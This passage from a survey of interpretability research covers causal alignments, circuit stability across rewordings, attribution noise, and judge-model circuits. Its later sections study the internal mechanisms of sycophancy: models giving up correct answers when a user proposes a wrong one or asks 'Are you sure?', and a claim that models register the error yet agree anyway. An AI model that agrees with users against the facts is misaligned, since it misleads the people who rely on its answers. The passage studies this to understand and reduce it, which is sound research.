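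Their experiments used indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Flexible alignments reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But IIA was low on names that had not been used to train the alignment. As the model trained, the IIA of linear alignments followed its accuracy on the task more closely, although it was sometimes higher.

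This suggests using only linear alignments and testing them on new material. The restriction may rule out little, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But linear alignments can fail too, as *Parasite Features* shows with the inert gender neuron. Suppose that a second direction controls whether the next verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive), and write each state as (gender, number). In invented units, "the man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb. Swapping the value along the diagonal between the two directions from "the woman" into "the man" gives (0, 0.5), which makes the verb plural. The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb's number, even though the gender neuron has no effect on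 its output.

The same paper reports a more realistic case, in which Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. A plausible hypothesis is that the model has a variable for whether to carry a one. A rotation failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a two-dimensional subspace, and changing it altered the tens digit as predicted. However, removing this subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not use the subspace to add, but not proof, because backup components could explain part of the result.

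### Predicting errors on unfamiliar prompts

Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation need not be unique if its purpose is to predict or control behaviour. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, put prediction to the test. They located causal variables on familiar prompts, mostly with DAS-style alignments in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then asked whether these variables revealed when the model would be wrong on altered prompts. There were five tasks:

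- IOI.
- PriceTag, which asks whether an item's cost lies between two bounds.
- RAVEL, which tests factual knowledge.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction to act as if it had forgotten Harry Potter.

Researchers made two changes to each task that should not affect the correct answer, such as adding typos, rephrasing the prompt or changing the language. The model's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 points.

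Their first method, counterfactual simulation, copies a located variable from a new question into several questions that the model has already answered correctly. It then measures how well the outputs match the causal model's predictions, given the language model's answer to the new question. If that answer came from the variable, the copied value should have the expected effect in all the other questions. Their second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the variable's possible values within the located subspace. If the classifier gives no value a high probability, the method predicts that the model's answer is wrong. Value probing takes less compute because it does not need a new run for every question that receives the copied value.

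Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own output and ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one alteration and the best confidence score for each task.

| Task and alteration | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Model's confidence | Probe at the last token |
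|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| IOI, new language | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| RAVEL, new examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Simulation had the best score on eight of the ten alterations, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. Value probing was much less consistent. On unaltered prompts, simulation had no such advantage, and the ordinary probe at the last token did better on PriceTag, MMLU and UnlearnHP. Few of the many features that predict errors on familiar prompts still do so when the wording changes.

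Simulation differs from ordinary probing both in which part of the activations it uses and in what it does with them. We can isolate the effect of location by comparing ordinary probes trained in different places. Averaged over the ten alterations, the AUC is 0.78 for probes on the causal variables, 0.71 for probes at the last token and 0.68 for probes on the background, the part of the activations outside those variables. Probing the causal variables therefore helps, though less than the full simulation does, and on some alterations the location makes no difference.

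Huang and colleagues suggest using this to choose between alignments that pass the same interchange tests, preferring the one that better predicts whether the model is right. IIA alone is not enough, because some variables in early layers strongly affect the answer but poorly predict whether it is correct, probably because the model computes them properly even when its answer ends up wrong. The method also depends on having a good causal model. For MMLU, the researchers knew only the multiple-choice format that all the questions share, and on unaltered prompts simulation predicted correctness slightly less well than the model's own confidence did.

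None of the ten alterations added a user's opinion. In Jake's problem, simulation should catch the error if the model still computes M as $15 and the remark changes the answer only later, because copying $15 into other questions would not give the results that B implies. But if the remark changes M itself to $10, the amount that leads to B, copying that value would give those results and simulation would miss the error.

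## Does a model use the same mechanism when the wording changes?

Patching can show that an attention head affects the answer to one set of prompts. To find out whether the head plays the same role when the tone changes, we can repeat the experiment in several environments and compare the effects. This applies ICP to a model's internals, with components as the candidate causes and patching effects in place of regression coefficients.

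For Jake's problem, we would patch between two prompts that have the same tone but different amounts of money. A large effect would then mean that the head carries information about the money. The numbers below are normalised logit differences, invented for illustration.

| Head | Polite | Rude | With a user's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

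Only head A qualifies. Head B has almost no effect when the user is rude, but its average of 0.22 would hide this. Head C's effect is the steadiest, but only because it is always close to zero. A test of stability alone would accept head C, just as an ICP test that compares only coefficients accepts the empty set. We therefore also have to require a minimum effect.

The logic differs from ICP's in two ways. First, ICP uses stability as evidence that a variable is a cause. Patching has already shown that a head has an effect, so we use stability only to learn how widely that effect holds. Second, ICP returns only the variables shared by all accepted subsets, so when a small sample lets extra subsets through, it returns fewer variables. If we keep every head that passes, a small sample leaves us with more heads, including unstable ones.

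### How similar is similar enough?

Suppose a fourth head has an effect of 0.40 in the polite environment and 0.34 in the rude one, and the standard error of the difference is 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.16. It includes zero, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference. But the data are also compatible with a gap of 0.16, which is two fifths of the head's effect in the polite environment.

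In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effects differ by at least a margin the researcher states in advance, say 0.10. The head counts as stable only if the data rule this out, which at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval must lie wholly inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.14, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. With about six times as many prompts, the same gap of 0.06 would have an interval from 0.03 to 0.09. The head would then count as stable, even though an ordinary test would detect a difference. An equivalence test therefore avoids the problem that Heinze-Deml and colleagues had with large samples.

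Someone has to choose the margin, because statistics can't determine it. The choice depends on how large a change in a head's effect would matter, for instance because it could flip the answer.

### Circuits that transfer in one direction

Rai and colleagues applied a related test to whole circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition, and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. They compared two variants only if these differed in one respect, such as the number of names. For each variant they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of edges, and measured its faithfulness on 200 new prompts from the other variant. The shortfall of variant i's circuit on variant j is

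Δ(i → j) = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

To allow for chance, they resampled each variant's test prompts twice, measured the gap between the two faithfulness scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The 95th percentile of these gaps is the variant's noise floor. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' noise floors. The table combines the results for GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

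| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some one-way transfers apparently occur because the harder prompts need everything the easier ones do, plus something more. Llama's circuit for IOI prompts with three names also works on prompts with two, where it scores 0.98 and the two-name circuit scores 0.90. On three-name prompts, the two-name circuit scores 0.57 and the three-name circuit scores 0.98.

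Other one-way transfers reveal little about mechanisms. Llama's circuit for prompts that name the recipient first ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave") has a faithfulness of 0.85 both on those prompts and on prompts with the first two names swapped. The circuit found on the swapped order scores 0.99 on its own prompts and 1.01 on the others. The pair counts as a one-way transfer because the second circuit scores higher on both orders, even though neither circuit does worse on the order it wasn't found on.

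The varying noise floors also make the verdicts hard to compare. Llama's addition circuits never fall short by more than about 3 points, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way because the floors for addition are as low as 1.3 points. For entity binding, the highest floor is 21.9 points, so a circuit could lose a fifth of the model's behaviour there and still pass, because passing means only that the researchers detected no shortfall. An equivalence test with one margin for every task would have separated the pairs that match from those that pass only because their data are noisy.

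The seven pairs that transfer in neither direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three come from replacing names with labels such as "Person X", which broke the transfer in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 56% on labels, while the circuit for labels scored 83%. On names, they scored 73% and 60%. Three more pairs involve questions about the last of eight boxes. One is marginal because Qwen's circuit for the eighth box falls short on the fourth by 5.9 points, just above the floor of 5.3.

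In 98 of the 136 pairs, the variants differ only in how many objects the prompt lists or which one it asks about. None changes the user's tone or adds an opinion. The closest thing to a rewording of Jake's problem is a set of three phrasings of an addition question, including "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?". Llama's circuits transferred almost perfectly between these phrasings, with scores between 0.96 and 1.03.

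### Sorting prompts by what the model does

One circuit can look faithful to two tasks because it contains parts of both mechanisms, even when the prompts aren't evenly split between the tasks. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts in a mixture, GPT-2's circuit was 88% as faithful to IOI as a dedicated circuit. But a circuit for a mixture doesn't always look faithful to both tasks. With a cruder attribution method, Llama's circuit for an even mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding.

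Rai and colleagues therefore group the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these marks into 20 numbers per prompt, then use a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Find one circuit for each group.

This method sorts prompts by the model's internal activity, while the methods that infer environments use labels and mistakes. On mixtures of tasks, it never put prompts from different tasks in the same group. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs without transfer. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% expected from random grouping.

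The circuits for these groups were less clear-cut. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker split. Random groups produced such a split in two of the seven. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, the method did not consistently beat random grouping. The method could flag a large difference between polite and rude prompts, but it might well miss a subtle one.

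### How much of the difference is noise?

Finding a circuit twice for the same kind of prompt gives two different circuits. When Rai and colleagues split one variant's prompts in half and found a circuit on each half, the overlap was 0.58 (edges in both circuits divided by edges in either). For different variants, the median overlap was 0.54 if the circuits transferred both ways and 0.45 if they transferred neither way. Two random selections of edges would have an overlap of 0.026. So most of the mismatch between two variants' circuits would appear even if the prompts were of the same kind.

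The choice of attribution method matters even more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models using EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer. For the same task, the two methods' sets of heads and feed-forward blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's sets for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

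*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the noise to a flaw in EAP-IG. The method multiplies an activation's total change between the two prompts by its average gradient, but activations can change unevenly from one prompt to the other. Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 1, and does not change in the second, when the gradient is 0. Its effect is 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4, but EAP-IG gives 4 × (1 + 0)/2 = 2. The paper's replacement, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by that step's change and gets 4. On fresh samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

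Even with CEAP, different wordings gave different circuits. In one task, GPT-2 Small had to favour a singular or plural verb after a phrase such as "The book on the table". The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise in the circuit search can't explain this, because it would lower the overlap within groups too.

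Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every wording. Interventions based on an incomplete circuit can also backfire. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence to make plural verbs more likely in another, but singular verbs became more likely instead. The evidence that circuits depend on the template comes mainly from GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which are tiny by current standards. Models trained to have mostly zero weights did not clearly do better. As the weights became sparser, circuits overlapped more between templates, but they also overlapped more between unrelated tasks, perhaps because each remaining part was used for more tasks.

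Faithfulness can also exaggerate differences. When the full model and the empty circuit behave almost alike, the denominator of the faithfulness score is near zero, so a small error looks very large. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 edges was 0.267 away from perfect faithfulness, while some larger circuits were about 80 away. Rai and colleagues had to exclude a 137th pair for the same reason, since its noise floor was about 122 points.

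### Different circuits and wrong answers

If two circuits really differ, the model's accuracy may differ too. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looks for this link with a measure that avoids deciding which edges belong to a circuit. Every edge e gets a score on every subtask s:

c_s(e) = average change in the model's performance measure on s when e is ablated

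Ranking the edges by score gives one list per subtask, and the rank correlation ρ between two lists measures how similarly the model processes the two subtasks. Circuit stability is the average ρ over pairs of subtasks, with more weight on common subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, circuit stability is the lowest of the resulting averages.

Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on addition, divided into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand (one to eight). Linking subtasks with a ρ of at least 0.6 produced about five families. Sums with the longer number first were in a different family from sums with the longer number second, although order doesn't affect the answer. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, sometimes by more than 20%. But the number of families depends heavily on the cutoff. There was only one family at a cutoff of 0.4, and most of the families appeared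 at cutoffs between 0.58 and 0.79, so the subtasks share some of the same mechanism and differ by degree.

A second experiment tested the model phi-1.5 on true-or-false expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" never changes its value, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40%. When the expression also contains "and", brackets can change the value. For example, "(not False) and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits also differed for these expressions, but accuracy held steady.

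Sun concludes that more stability is not always better. Stability alone is also a limited predictor of performance, since the circuits changed in both cases but the model did badly in only one. To interpret the change, we have to know whether the edit should affect the answer, so invariance training needs controls in which the correct answer changes.

In the last experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged sports statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" (he plays soccer). Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised both accuracy and circuit stability. But Sun split these questions into subtasks at random rather than by type, so, as Sun acknowledges, this is closer to measuring how much the circuit varies between samples. All three experiments are correlational, and a change that makes questions easier could raise both accuracy and stability.

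### The same head with different inputs

Noise explains much of the mismatch between circuits, but the difference between GPT-2's circuits for the two groups of sentence templates looks real. It is less clear that a different set of edges means the model solves the problem differently. That depends partly on the size of the parts we compare.

Li and Subramani measured this directly. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores as that prompt's circuit. Parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss from zeroing another task's circuit. The table gives median reuse and the average gap.

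| Parts compared | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

At the level of whole components, a model seems to use one mechanism for nearly every prompt in a task, and much the same one for other tasks. At the level of neurons, the same model seems to use a new mechanism for each of those prompts. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features, did not resolve this discrepancy. Their features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

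High reuse can therefore mean that a component does general work that many tasks need. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the token that marks the start of the text. A head like A in the toy table might be stable for the same reason if we measured its effect by setting it to zero. Patching between prompts with different amounts partly guards against this, because a head whose output doesn't depend on the amounts will have no effect.

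*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examines the signals that a model's components send to each other. Its method, ACC++, traces a circuit from a single run on one prompt. When an attention head attends strongly to a token, ACC++ splits the vectors reaching the head into contributions from earlier components, each along one direction that the head is sensitive to. It then removes the most influential contributions until the head's attention to that token drops below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend to the token.

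Researchers traced the circuits that language models use on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, with two name orders and 15 wordings. GPT-2 Small's circuits split clearly by name order, Pythia-160M's grouped by wording, and Gemma-2 2B's didn't split clearly by either. Comparing signals generally separated the templates better than comparing only lists of components.

GPT-2's circuits for the two name orders still have parts in common, and Franco and colleagues found three patterns:

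- Head 9 in layer 5 receives almost the same signals in both orders, so it seems to do the same job.
- Head 9 in layer 9, which helps to copy the recipient's name to the output, appears in both circuits but receives very different signals. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the signals mark Kelly as the second item of a pair. When the recipient comes first, they reflect looser cues about parallel structure.
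- Head 2 in layer 3 receives nearly the same signals in one order as head 7 in layer 4 does in the other, so two different heads can play one role.

A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are suggestive at best. But the patterns show two ways a head-by-head test could fail. It could accept the copying head even though the model identifies the recipient differently, and it could reject the two interchangeable heads even though they play the same role.

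Sun and Wu and colleagues both regard duplicate mechanisms as a weakness, since a model with one general method would need less machinery. That seems right for addition with the operands swapped, but reading different wordings correctly sometimes requires different processing. Pythia's circuit for "were commuting to the station" uses one head in a place where its circuit for "were working at the store" does not. The first sentence contains an additional "to", and the head apparently helps to mark the later "to" as introducing the recipient. A model that processed both sentences in exactly the same way could confuse the two uses of "to".

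Requiring every edge to stay the same is therefore too strict. For Jake's problem, it would be enough if polite and rude wordings led to the same intermediate amount, in the same form, and the later steps used it in the same way. We could check this with an interchange intervention across tones. We would repeat the earlier swap, but move the vector that supposedly holds $20 from a polite question into a rude one and see whether the answer still changes to $40. If it does, the later steps can use the amount whatever tone it came from, even if different heads put it there. If the swap works within each tone but fails between them, the model probably stores the amount in a different form for each.

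## Which parts of a model carry the context, and which do the reasoning?

The clearest separation between context and reasoning so far is for one kind of context, a user's stated opinion. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on four-option science questions. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when a user endorsed a particular wrong option.

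### One question, three prompts

Suppose the right answer is helium, option D, and hydrogen is option B. The model answers D on the clean prompt and B on the cued prompt, which adds "I believe the answer is (B)". A label-swapped prompt has no opinion but swaps the two letters, so helium is now option B. The model answers B again, which is now correct.

We need the label swap to distinguish heads that carry the user's view from heads that help output the letter B for any reason. If we compare only the clean and cued runs, both look like causes of sycophancy. In the label-swapped run, where no user has expressed a view, only the heads that help output the letter still matter.

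Chen and colleagues first copied the whole residual stream at the last token from the clean run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. In Llama, whose layers run from 0 to 31, this had almost no effect on the label-swapped runs up to layer 16, then abruptly restored the answer D. In the cued runs, it began to restore D at about layer 12. So information about the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model selects a letter. At first, that information is not in the form of an answer. The logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer, gives every letter a probability near 25% until layer 16, with or without an opinion.

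Patching single heads showed the same division. Among heads up to layer 16, a head's effect in the cued runs only weakly predicted its effect in the label-swapped runs (correlation 0.26). Among later heads, the correlation was 0.85. The researchers call the early heads that matter only in the cued runs "opinion heads" and the later ones "answer-retrieval heads". In the cued runs, linear probes could read the user's option from the opinion heads' output much better than they could read the correct option. The probes could also use the retrieval heads' output to read whichever answer the model was about to give.

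Opinion heads seem to carry a pointer, such as "the answer the user named", more than the answer itself. When the researchers moved a retrieval head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one, the first question's wrong answer became much more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect, presumably because the pointer refers to something else in the new prompt.

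### How the answer is fetched

Retrieval heads do not work out the answer either. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied this step using passages that argue for a wrong option with logic, credentials or emotion. In four model families, a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the passages' effect on the answer. The strongest one in Llama-3 copies whichever option it attends to. It is in layer 17, where retrieval also begins in Chen and colleagues' Llama model. Restoring this head's attention pattern from the clean run, without changing the information at the options, raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points, compared with 47 points for replacing its entire output.

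A head's attention to an option depends on the match between the vector at the last token and the vector at that option. In Sun and colleagues' prompts, the passage comes before the options, and earlier heads that attend to its keywords change the vectors at the options. Chen and colleagues found the opinion signal at the last token instead. Context can therefore redirect the same copying step by changing either vector, and blocking one route may not block the other.

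Deciding which option is true must happen in other parts of the model, and none of these comparisons can locate them because all three prompts ask the same question. Chen and colleagues also left out subjects such as mathematics, because multi-step calculation probably relies on other mechanisms. For Jake's problem, we might expect opinion heads to point to B and retrieval heads to fetch it, but we still wouldn't know which parts work out $15 and then $30.

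### Switching the opinion heads off

If opinion heads do little besides carrying opinions, setting their output to zero should reduce sycophancy without harming answers to clean prompts. This is a harsher test than patching because it also removes anything else the heads contribute. The table gives results for both interventions. The researchers chose only questions that the model answered wrongly when cued, so every cued answer was wrong before either intervention.

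| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer before retrieval | 16 | 17 | 27 |
| Sycophantic answers left after patching | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads) |
| Largest gain on cued prompts from zeroing one head | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |
| Largest loss on clean prompts from zeroing one head | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

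Events happen in the same order in all three models, but Llama concentrates the opinion signal in fewer heads. Removing it from Mistral or Gemma would require disturbing more of the model.

All the opinions in this experiment were wrong, so it can't show whether a model without its opinion heads would still benefit from a user who is right. Shapira and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would, since the weights they removed to reduce sycophancy also helped models accept good corrections. After the removal, the models could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from a few examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context.

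### Other phrasings, and "Are you sure?"

The opinion heads are not tied to the letter B. Chen and colleagues repeated the patching in Llama with three other kinds of prompt:

- free-form trivia questions without lettered options;
- conversations in which the user objects to a correct answer and proposes another;
- opinions that describe an option without using its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" for hydrogen.

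In each case, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before, and the heads' effects correlated with the original ones at 0.73 to 0.86.

When a user objects without proposing an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), a largely different set of heads is involved. Only four of the top ten heads matched, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Probes could recover the original correct answer from several of the heads that mattered only for this kind of objection. The researchers infer that these heads suppress that answer, so the model gives a different one. This is plausible, but the probes show only that the heads contain the information, not that they suppress it.

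Mistral also used largely different heads for the two kinds of pressure. Gemma gave in to "Are you sure?" on only 0.8% of questions, compared with 38.6% for Llama and 10.7% for Mistral. That left 12 examples, too few to compare its heads. A method that finds and protects against opinion heads would therefore miss "Are you sure?", one of the most common ways to push a model off a correct answer, at least in Llama and Mistral.

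### Does the model register the user's mistake?

Another experiment that silenced heads had the opposite result. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, zeroed a small set of heads in Gemma-2-2B, and the model's agreement with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%.

The results probably differ because the two methods select different heads. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that carry the user's choice. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones. A head that only identifies the user's choice should respond similarly to both, so this comparison favours heads that react to the error. Silencing the heads that carry the user's choice should reduce sycophancy, while silencing those that react to the error should increase it. To confirm this, someone would have to compare both sets of heads in the same model.

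Pandey also ranked heads by how differently they respond to true and false statements when no user is present. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads for sycophancy also ranked at the top on this measure. Pandey calls the shared set a sycophancy-lying circuit and concludes that models detect the user's error and agree anyway. The shared heads remained in an updated Llama 70B model, even though its new training had cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%.

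The evidence that these heads detect errors is weaker than the evidence that they affect agreement. After Pandey silenced them, Gemma-2-2B judged isolated statements as accurately as before (70%, compared with 69%), so even if the heads carry a "this is wrong" signal, the model evidently doesn't need them to recognize a false statement. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also held steady, but at 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the same heads also respond when a user states a view on a contested question with no factual answer, but they then write to the residual stream in a nearly perpendicular direction, so the label "error detector" is too narrow for a whole head.

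*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described sycophancy as a late override of what the model has learned. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed the user's answer and the correct one separating at around layers 16 to 19, which fits the later account of retrieval. But the correct answer never gained a clear lead on the cued prompts, so there was no settled answer to override. The logit lens also could not have shown the opinion arriving at layer 12, because the opinion had not yet taken the form of an answer. Patching did not settle the timing, because Wang and colleagues replaced activations only at or near the end of the network, where the answer is almost complete.

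Their seven models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "They believe", by 13.6% on average. Chen and colleagues varied how the user identified an answer but did not attribute the answer to someone else, so it is still unknown whether the same heads carry a third party's view.

### One judgment in two answer formats

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, but a grade can depend on how the prompt asks for it. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a model makes one judgment and expresses it in two ways.

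They used the same material to find one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for labels such as yes and no. They call the edges that the two circuits share the latent evaluator. The remaining edges, mostly in late layers, are task formatters, which turn a judgment into a particular kind of answer. For judgments of grammar in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads they analyzed were in both circuits, 9 were only in the rating circuit and 5 were only in the yes-or-no circuit.

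To check that the shared part is specific to judging, they zeroed its components and tested the model's knowledge. Zeroing whole components damages a model whatever those components do, so they also zeroed random sets of the same size for comparison. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions about clinical knowledge.

| Model | Shared components | Intact | Without shared components | Without random components |
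|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 feed-forward blocks | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 feed-forward blocks | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 feed-forward blocks | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 feed-forward blocks | 79% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 feed-forward blocks | 79% | 18% | 56% |

Removing edges of the shared evaluator made ratings collapse in the first four models, so the evaluator seems to matter more for judging than for knowledge. But the two smallest models still lost about 30 points of clinical knowledge, which looks small only in comparison with the random removals, which reduced them to guessing. The control is also imprecise, since the 63% for Qwen2.5-14B is an average of three trials with a standard deviation of 31 points.

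The separation fails in Gemma-3-12B. Removing the three shared heads lowered its clinical score from 79% to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. Feldhus and colleagues found that the model's evaluator overlaps heavily with circuits for recalling facts. Neither the larger Gemma model nor the smaller Qwen model has this problem to the same degree, so size alone doesn't explain it.

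ICP intersects sets of predictors that have passed a statistical test, which limits its risk of naming a false cause. Feldhus and colleagues make one list of important edges for each format and intersect the two lists. Neither list has passed such a test, so nothing limits how often the intersection contains parts that do no evaluating. Both lists will include any component that helps to process all text, as well as any that does a different job in each format, like the GPT-2 head that copies a name in response to different signals. The outcome also depends on how many edges the researchers keep, and if they kept every edge, the "evaluator" would be the entire model.

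We could get a more limited guarantee by testing each component on fresh prompts for an effect on ratings and, separately, for an effect on yes-or-no answers, and keeping it only if both effects are significant at the 5% level. A component with no effect in one of the formats would then pass both tests at most 5% of the time. With 500 components, each test would need a level of 0.01% to keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%. Passing both tests would still not show that a component does the same thing in both formats.

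A more direct test is to move the judgment from one format to the other. Feldhus and colleagues took the evaluator's activations from a prompt that deserved a top rating and inserted them into a prompt that would normally get a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped at least 99% of the answers to the positive label on four of five tasks. Results were poor elsewhere. Of the 24 model-task combinations with results, six had flip rates above 90% and eleven had rates below 10%.

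Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failure between formats to the formatters, which may be unable to use a judgment encoded in an unfamiliar pattern. In support, they found that pushing the evaluator's activations along a single direction, from worse to better, still changed the output. However, within the rating format, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the judgment in 21 of 25 combinations. As with swaps across tones, success within a format and failure between formats may mean that many models store the judgment differently for each format. The evidence for a shared evaluator is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B and much weaker in the other models.

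### Directions that paraphrases barely change

The parts that stay stable need not be whole components. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for stable directions in the residual stream. They started from a question such as "What is the official language of France?", wrote paraphrases of it, and wrote other questions with a different meaning, some close (France's currency) and some remote (South America's longest river). At a given layer, they recorded how far each new version moved the vector at the last token. For a direction v, they then computed

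λ(v) = (average squared movement along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared movement along v when only the wording changes)

If changes of meaning produce a value of 4 along one direction and paraphrases produce 0.1, the ratio λ is 40. If the values along another direction are 3 and 2, λ is 1.5. The directions with the highest λ form the invariant subspace, and everything perpendicular to it counts as nuisance.

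The method uses ten paraphrases of each question to find these directions. In a residual stream of 4,000 numbers, ten paraphrases can differ from the original along at most ten independent directions, so the stream looks perfectly stable along the other 3,990. Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator of λ to keep it finite, and they test the result on held-out paraphrases.

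The test replaces the invariant part of one question's vector with that of another question and leaves the nuisance part alone. It then measures the change in the model's next-token probabilities by the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. In Llama-3-8B, the divergence was 0.04 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, 0.36 when it came from a question with a different meaning in the same group, and 0.99 when it came from a question in an unrelated group. Eight other models gave similar results.

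The low figure for paraphrases is less informative than it looks. The method chose directions along which paraphrases differ little, so swapping in a paraphrase's values hardly changes the vector. A change that small would have little effect on the output for almost any set of directions. A fairer comparison would make every swap change the vector by the same amount, then test whether the output still responds more to changes in meaning than to changes in wording.

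Swapping the nuisance part noticeably changed the output, although it should have been harmless. The change was about as large for paraphrases as for questions with a different meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the nuisance part still contains some of the meaning. Deleting it to protect a model from changes of wording could therefore damage its answers. The method also finds a separate invariant subspace for each of the 1,400 groups of questions, so it does not supply one set of directions to protect in every prompt.

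### Tone, long conversations and written reasoning

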